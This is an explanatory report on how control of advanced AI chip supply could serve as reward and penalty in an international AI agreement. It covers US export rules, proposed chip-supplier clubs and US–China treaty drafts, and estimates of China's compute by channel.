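# Chip Supply as Inducement and Sanction in Negotiating an AI Agreement

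## What leverage over chip supply is and who holds it

Chip leverage is the bargaining power a state gains when another state wants advanced AI chips and cannot get as many, or as good, from anyone else. The United States and a handful of partners hold most of it. Their firms design and manufacture nearly all of the most capable AI chips and build the machines used to make them. China also makes AI chips, but in much smaller numbers. The states that control supply could therefore offer another state access to chips in return for limits on AI development that they could verify, and threaten to stop supply if that state cheated.

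### Why AI projects need so many chips

Training an AI model mostly consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers, adding up the results, adjusting the model slightly and repeating the process. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, which is also needed to run a finished model for users. It performs thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. One accelerator would still need thousands of years to train a leading model, so developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The resulting processing capacity is usually called compute.

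Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so it ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips. The research organisation Epoch AI's best guesses, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, are that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 and that the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them.

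### The supply chain, step by step

Chip supply starts with design, and the largest designer in Voronoi's count of five firms is Nvidia, in California. It shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65% of the five firms' total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD and Amazon a little over 220,000 each, and Huawei, the only Chinese firm on the list, 132,000. Designers need software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, and that software comes largely from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's overview of the semiconductor industry lists it among the industry's chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that so few suppliers can perform that they can deny others the product.

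Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. Most of the fabrication happens at TSMC in Taiwan. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a data vendor's briefing, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90%, against 6% for South Korea, 3% for the United States and 1% for China.

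A processor can only work as fast as data reach it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, supplies that data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce HBM. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon, with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. TSMC also dominates this step, with roughly 90% of capacity, according to an estimate in Global Trade Review's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*.

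Server assembly provides the least leverage in the supply chain, because there are several contract manufacturers and a buyer who loses one can go to another. The largest is Foxconn of Taiwan. The last step is rental. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta run large businesses renting it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that even OpenAI reportedly rents most of the compute it uses, on long-term contracts.

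A chokepoint is different from a shortage, because TSMC could deny a customer its chips whether or not supply was tight. In 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four big American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity and could get more by outbidding other customers. Memory was much scarcer. By the second half of 2025 the same four firms took nearly all of it, and Epoch AI expects supply to stay tight through 2027. Shortage matters to a bargain because chips promised to one country must come out of another customer's order, and chips withheld from that country are easy to sell elsewhere.

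### How a US export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the system, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter must apply for a licence depends on the item, the reason it is controlled and the destination. The outcome of an application depends largely on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS may grant a licence with conditions.

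On 15 January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 from the first standard to the second for buyers in China, as part of a revenue arrangement President Trump had announced the month before. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an applicant must now certify that the United States has enough of the product, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American users, and that the customer has sufficient security procedures. A third party must also test the chips in the United States before they leave.

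An export licence can carry conditions, which could in principle include limits on AI development. BIS has also changed the terms for a whole class of chips by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would take away most of this freedom to act without Congress by requiring a joint resolution before BIS could license certain chips for China.

### Why the rules reach Taiwan and the Netherlands

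American export regulations matter largely because they apply abroad, since the H200 is made in Taiwan. American-origin items remain subject to the regulations anywhere in the world, so a resale between two foreign countries can require a licence from Washington. Foreign products are also covered if they contain more than a set minimum (*de minimis*) share of American content. The foreign direct product rule can cover goods with no American parts if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Compute Law Blog traces the version for advanced computing chips to section 734.9(h) of the regulations. TSMC's chips meet the rule's technology requirement because its factories depend on American tools and its customers design with American software.

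BIS enforces these rules abroad. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a penalty of about $36 million against Bosch, the German engineering group, over sensors and automotive software for Huawei. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made these products in plants whose major components derived from American technology. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million after it moved assembly of some machines to South Korea and wrongly concluded that this made them foreign goods.

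Both the Dutch and American governments can restrict ASML's exports. The Netherlands licenses them, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that since 2022 Washington has mostly worked through the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict equipment sales. Washington could also act alone, because ASML's machines contain American technology, including an EUV light source from San Diego. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants Washington to raise that possibility with its allies. He complains that in April 2026, under the joint controls, ASML was still servicing machines already in China and Tokyo Electron of Japan was still selling key inputs to Chinese firms.

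### Finished chips, the means to make them, and remote access

A government can supply or withhold finished chips or the means to make them, including lithography machines, design software, separately sold memory and foundry services. It can also permit or forbid remote access, which is the use over a network of chips in a data centre in another country.

Chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to chips work differently as bargaining tools. A delivered chip keeps working even if relations later break down. Chipmaking equipment helps the buyer more in the long run and does more to end its dependence on the supplier, although the machines need servicing and spare parts. The operator can end remote access by closing the account, and the buyer then keeps nothing.

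The categories also overlap. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls closed that market. But every H200 contains 141 gigabytes of the same kind of memory, so licensing finished chips restores some of the access that the component controls removed.

US export controls long failed to cover remote access to chips. Under the earlier rules, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. A data centre outside those countries that was not owned by a Chinese-headquartered company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. As National Law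 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, chips now need a licence if the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, which is a tiny fraction of what the leading developers have.

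The rule covers chips that a data centre already has if the operator starts using them for such customers. Operators who already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also now requires foundries and packaging firms worldwide to obtain a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS reviews the data-centre applications case by case, so Washington could attach conditions to remote access too. How well the rule works will depend on how much foreign data centres learn and disclose about who owns their customers.

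### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the standard theory of this kind of power. It argues that global networks of finance, information and production concentrate around a few hubs, and everyone else comes to depend on them. This happens because a newcomer tends to connect to whatever node already has the most connections, since the partners, economies of scale and know-how are there. Businesses build such networks for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to coerce. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives.

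Farrell and Newman distinguish two effects. The *chokepoint effect* is a state's capacity to limit or penalise others' use of a hub. The *panopticon effect* is its capacity to gather information from whatever passes through it.

To have leverage, a state with a central position in a network also needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give orders to the firms that run it. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two cases. SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, carries payment messages among some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could extract information from SWIFT and have members expelled, and in 2012 it disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks. The United States could also gather information from the internet, but it had no domestic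 institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

Chips meet most of these conditions. The hubs are few, and BIS has the legal power to give the orders. But many of the hubs are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, so US leverage depends partly on those countries, even with the foreign direct product rule. Chips also differ from SWIFT in an important way. A bank cut off from SWIFT immediately loses the ability to send messages through it, whereas an accelerator that has reached its buyer keeps running without anyone's permission. Control over chip production can therefore limit new supply but not the use of chips already delivered. Only rented compute can be cut off the way SWIFT access can.

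The panopticon effect gets less attention in arguments about chips, but an agreement would probably rely on it heavily. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that because so few firms fabricate AI chips, package them and supply their memory, an international regime could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Still, the hubs that let a state stop chips could also help it check whether the other side was keeping the promises it made in return for them.

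### One asset as reward and as penalty

The *sender* is the state that offers or withholds supply, and the *target* is the state whose conduct it wants to change. An *inducement* is a benefit the sender promises in return for that change. A *sanction* is a penalty the sender threatens or imposes, here mainly a *cutoff*, which ends supply. *Leverage* is how much better off the target is with access to supply than with its best alternative.

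A little algebra shows how the reward and the penalty compete. Let *A* be the compute that the target could add each year with full access, *B* what it could add by its best alternative, and *S* what it actually adds under the sender's present rules. Then:

- what the sender can still offer is *A* − *S*;
- what the sender can still take away is *S* − *B*;
- the two add up to *A* − *B*, the leverage.

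Suppose that *A* is 10 million H100-equivalents a year and *B* is 4 million (invented figures). If tight controls hold the target to 5 million, the sender can offer 5 million more but can threaten the loss of only 1 million. If the sender relaxes the controls until the target gets 9 million, it can threaten the loss of 5 million but can offer only 1 million more. No level of controls gives the sender both a large reward to offer and a large threat, because it can only threaten to withhold supply that it still allows. Once Washington barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, it could no longer threaten to do so and could only offer to allow them again.

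As deliveries begin under an agreement, the sender would have less reward left to offer but would gain a flow of chips that it could later cut off. In exchange, it gives up chips that the target keeps, unless it supplies remote access instead. The sender's total leverage can also change, because a target that has lived through a cutoff, or expects one, has reason to spend on its own factories. If it does, *B* rises, and later offers and threats both lose value.

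*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), which is mainly about countries such as the Gulf states, describes three camps in the American debate about chip exports. The first would keep the technology within a small circle of allies, and the second would sell it widely before competitors do. In the terms above, the first would hold *S* down at *B* for the countries it excludes and the second would let *S* rise to *A*, in both cases regardless of what those countries did. Only the third camp, whose strategy Winter-Levy calls leverage, would bargain, by making supply depend on concessions. This strategy relies most on the sender's judgement. A government that underrates its leverage gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and one that overrates it loses the deal and perhaps the market. Supporters of the strategy want to bargain soon because they expect growing Chinese production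 to reduce the leverage.

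## Proposed agreements that make chip access depend on compliance

Under several agreements proposed since 2024, a country would get advanced chips only if it accepted limits on AI development. Some are clubs, in which the states that control chip supply set conditions for everyone who buys from them. Others are bargains between the United States and China, which both build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A club can punish violations by refusing to sell chips, but the United States and China each train their own models, so they would need some further reason to keep their promises.

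### Clubs of chip suppliers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards against catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members, to compensate for the burden of regulation. They would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing, so that non-members who accept no such burden could not undercut the other two commitments.

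A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors, fellow members and the intelligence services of the larger states would check for violations. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe warns that a state could collect chips or a copy of a model, then leave the club and keep them. His list of possible benefits includes subsidised use of models, reserved capacity for running them, training for local staff and cash. Of these, the provider can withdraw only the first two once they have been granted, so they suit a club that worries about defectors.

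The JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment on the proposal, asks what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back. It also warns that excluded states could form a rival coalition if they learned to make their own chips. It therefore recommends admitting countries with the potential to become independent, even if they are not like-minded. That advice is sensible, but the club would have the least leverage over these members because they could eventually do without its chips.

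Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes tying chip access more directly to compliance. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether states followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the exporting countries would promise not to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed or refused the check, until it complied. Only the five countries that host the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain would have to take an active part.

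Belfield would build this up in four phases: a registry of chips, records of custody with random audits, security features in the chips, and finally the refusal to sell. The first three would also help enforce ordinary export controls, so governments could start on them without deciding on the fourth.

He expects that the refusal to supply chips will hurt because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations appear so quickly that a country without access soon cannot compete at the frontier, even though its old chips still run. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep the country behind, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, since old chips can still train the kind of models the leaders trained a year or two earlier.

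Belfield also acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a test set by others, and China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He answers that the present controls already create these incentives, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. This answer works for China, but less well for a country that can buy chips now and would face a new condition.

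### Bargains between the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that believes superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that many to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

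Every cluster with more processing capacity than 16 H100s would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10²² operations. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ would therefore take them about two years, so the drafters are willing to exempt smaller clusters.

Access to chips serves mainly as an incentive for other countries to join the agreement. Only parties to it could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, or the factories that make them. In a later post about countries that don't join, MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's supervised clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and that poorer members would get technical help and pay a lower share of the costs. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of AI services developed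 in those countries.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same cap on training and sets rules for trade in chips. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment would get no presumption of approval even between parties. According to the treaty's notes, this is because chips stay useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join, build a chip industry, withdraw and keep producing chips. Outsiders could still rent compute in member countries, under monitoring, although the notes leave open the possibility of banning that too.

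Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a more modest bargain. He supported the chip controls in 2023, but after visiting China he told The Wire China in May 2026 that the controls had not kept the country from building powerful AI. He wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop the release of open weights, the files that let anyone download a model and run it. In return, Washington could loosen or remove the controls, though he would not give them up unilaterally. What to do with them before talks begin is a separate dispute.

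Mallaby mainly wants to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and he would leave the rivalry between the two states mostly to deterrence. His terms are therefore much lighter than a cap on training. Anyone can check whether a company has published a model's weights, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a government has reviewed a model seriously.

### The terms side by side

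| | O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Scher and colleagues: draft agreement | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: draft treaty | Mallaby in The Wire China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | US and democratic allies first; open to most states that accept the terms | Chip-producing allies, then states that pass the agency's check | US and China first, then as many states as possible | As many states as possible | US and China, then everyone else |
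| What members promise | Safety rules, benefit-sharing, joint export controls | Safeguards, chip tracking, no large sales to uncertified states | Cap on training, monitored clusters, research limits | Cap on training, monitored clusters, research limits | Review before release, no open weights |
| What they receive | Access to frontier AI and help in using it | Large imports of advanced chips | Monitored chips, access to AI infrastructure, security | Monitored chips, easy purchases from other parties | For China, looser chip controls |
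| What non-members lose | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models | Large imports of advanced chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Not specified |
| Who finds a violation | Inspectors and fellow members | The international agency | US and China, each checking for itself | Majority of a 15-member council | Not specified |
| What follows | Expulsion, loss of chips and software | No large sales until the state complies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, then protective action | Not specified |

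The two draft treaties differ most in who judges a violation. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the only initial seats on an executive council that must approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus. As worded, this would let either country block the council from approving an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues also want both countries to continue their own intelligence work, so in practice each would judge whether the other had violated the treaty.

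The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council five seats on its fifteen-seat council, and no member has a veto. A majority could therefore rule against the United States or China. This makes the voting rule fairer, but it also makes both countries harder to persuade to sign. Even after such a ruling, the council could only call for sanctions, and the governments with legal authority over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would still have to stop the shipments.

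In a club, the same governments would largely write the rules, watch for violations and impose the penalty. A buyer would have reason to fear that they might cut off its chips over an unrelated dispute. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members, but does not say which ones.

### How far the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model

All these proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment and materials for it. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.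 Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbours were under inspection.

The clubs are modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states accept limits and inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield points in particular to Article III, which ties exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to IAEA safeguards. The precedent may also help with Taiwan, whose status any deal between Washington and Beijing would have to accommodate. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but Scher and colleagues note that it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

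Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear suppliers' group restricts, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. MIRI also expects the useful chip stock of a country outside the coalition to shrink as chips break down or become obsolete, whereas weapons-grade uranium remains usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last.

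Telling permitted use from forbidden use is harder. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School raised a similar objection with Mallaby, who reports it in The Wire China. A civilian reactor looks fundamentally different from a weapon, Goldsmith argued, but the civilian and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate in a treaty. The same cluster can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors therefore have to find out how the chips in a building are being used, as well as count them.

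The compute needed for a given level of AI capability also falls quickly over time, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level at which their monitoring starts. Because of this decline, both draft treaties restrict research as well as chips, and an agreement that covered only chips would have to keep lowering its limits.

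The obligations also differ. The NPT let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest, and Belfield expects similar complaints of unfairness about certified and uncertified states. The MIRI draft would stop everyone, including the two leading countries. Leaving would also be harder. An NPT party can withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons. Under the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to see what would compel China or the United States to do so, short of the protective action that the draft allows as a last resort.

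The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its model inspection agreement came more than a decade later. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades too. His design relies on a lead in chipmaking, which may not last as long as the negotiations.

### Which designs need China to depend on foreign chips

China already makes some of its own AI chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades away from self-sufficiency and that there was little smuggling. By April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* called it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling was reportedly widespread and growing.

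Of these proposals, the Secure Chips Agreement relies most on China needing foreign chips. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, so the agreement would affect China only by denying it chips. Chips for Peace has the same weakness if China does not join. O'Keefe acknowledges that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the club would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

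A club's purpose determines how much dependence it needs. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, defends them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with Mallaby. He says that Chinese developers complain of too little compute, and that being six months behind will be a greater disadvantage as training runs grow. If so, the controls can keep China behind without stopping its progress. A club trying to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model needs far more dependence, because a six-month delay only postpones the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about that much time.

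Their own design does not depend on China lacking chips. Chinese clusters would be under the same monitoring as American ones, and the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would halt chip production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. China's membership would also help the coalition, because Chinese chip firms could otherwise supply the countries it excluded. With those firms also closed to outsiders, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

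Such an agreement instead depends on both governments believing that racing towards superintelligence endangers them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. Without that belief, supervised compute is a poor reward for a country that would have to give up its most advanced training runs to get it.

Mallaby's bargain can also work if China can do without American chips, provided Beijing wants the controls lifted. He argues that Washington would lose little by loosening them because they only "slow China a bit", but if so, the offer is also worth little to China. If McGuire is right, the offer is valuable to China, but Washington would be giving up a growing advantage.

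Early evidence suggests that finished chips may be a weak inducement. Brookings reports that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but that none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Mallaby has another reason to think an offer to lift the controls would matter to China, which is that China sees them as an act of aggression. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment and help from people with American connections, so Beijing could refuse the H200 and still want the other restrictions lifted.

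## Measuring how much a supplier can offer or withhold

How much Washington can offer China or withhold from it depends partly on how much compute China has, where that compute comes from, and how much American decisions could add or remove. Published estimates differ widely, partly because smugglers and cloud customers keep their business private and partly because analysts count different things.

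### The procedure

A sender can estimate its leverage in five steps:

1. Choose the quantity to measure: either the compute that the target can use on a given date, or the compute that it adds in a year.
2. List every channel through which the target gets compute: its own chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips and chips it rents abroad.
3. Convert each channel to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100.
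4. Mark the channels that the sender can close, and estimate how much of each would really close.
5. Subtract whatever the target could replace from other sources. What remains is the loss that the sender can threaten.

The size of an offer comes from the same procedure, applied to supply that the present rules forbid.

The choice of quantity matters because refusing a licence reduces only the compute a target adds, whereas closing a cloud account reduces the compute it can use that day. Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters because chips differ greatly in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs in China and about 1.5 million H20s, slow chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American rules. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed and an Ascend about 77%, so the H20s come to 224,000 H100-equivalents and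 the Ascends, though fewer than half as many, come to 499,000.

### China's compute by channel

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published its count in April 2026. It covers all four channels:

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total | What Washington can close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | Some foreign inputs to future production |
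| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | New sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | New deliveries, if it finds the smugglers |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | Capacity already in use |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Remote access is the hardest to count. To estimate it, ChinaTalk combined ranges for known sites, such as a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, with a multiplier for undiscovered sites. It also asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that Chinese firms also rent from data centres inside the United States but prefer third countries, because Washington can collect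 intelligence more easily at home.

A companion ChinaTalk article with the same main title starts from demand instead. Nick Corvino calculates that China's developers need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and serve their models. He then assumes that the country uses only 20% of its capacity, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk finds the match between the two independent estimates somewhat reassuring, but the 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 15% it would be 3.7 million.

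Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a second, more detailed estimate of smuggling, working from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these belong to two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is detected but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

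On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the volume each handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. That gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure. The two agree fairly well on the number of chips but differ more on which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The figures for 2024 also depend on the mix of chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for that year. ChinaTalk counted these as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI converted the same estimate to only 103,000, because CNAS had assumed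 that about a third of the chips were older and slower.

Customs records offer a rough check on the scale of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. These records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale that the indictments describe.

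### What each percentage measures

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reported the forecast in November 2026, after the new American rule on remote access had made both sources uncertain. The institute's estimate for renting is close to ChinaTalk's 36%.

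The 7% for smuggling is far below Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute, partly because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of about a million rented chips lowers the smuggled share to about 23%. The Institute for Progress forecast is for a later date, when the total will have grown, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

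China's share of the world's compute depends on whether an analyst counts ownership, location or use. Chinese owners held about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, or 1.12 million of 20.2 million, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who used Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that these data do not track who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that they also cover only five manufacturers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. Epoch AI also reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in China. ChinaTalk's total for the compute China uses comes to about 14%. Someone planning a cutoff needs the count by use, because a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia has a different owner.

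These figures are all shares of a total. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire instead compares two countries' production in one year. He predicts that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. This ratio doesn't measure China's dependence on foreign chips, because it leaves out how much compute China uses. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips provide less than 5% of the world's compute but almost a third of China's.

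The ratio measures how far behind China would be with only its own production, and the share measures how much it would lose if a foreign channel closed. A government will care more about the ratio if it mainly fears losing a race, and more about the share if it needs to keep existing services running.

Other estimates of the ratio are similar. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4%. This leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side and the smaller designers on the Chinese side. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1% to 2% for Huawei against the whole United States.

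Bernstein analysts put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors at 66% in 2024 and expect it to fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chinese developers could still be using Nvidia's chips after such a fall, because they can rent them abroad.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of compute inside China when compute is measured by rated speed, but adds that this may not reflect real performance. A chip's rated speed is the most arithmetic it can do per second when data always arrive on time, and in practice data often arrive late.

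Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates each answer. The H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 at this work, even though it counts as only 15% of an H100. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimating how many users China can serve therefore requires a different total from estimating how large a model it can train.

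Chip comparisons can also mislead when they mix speeds measured at different numerical precisions. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's new Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, whereas Epoch AI gives the 950 series only half the speed of an H100. Epoch AI's figures suggest that precision explains the difference. The H100 performs about 2 quadrillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and has no faster 4-bit mode. The 950 reaches that speed only with 4-bit numbers, which are easier to compute with, and performs 1 quadrillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

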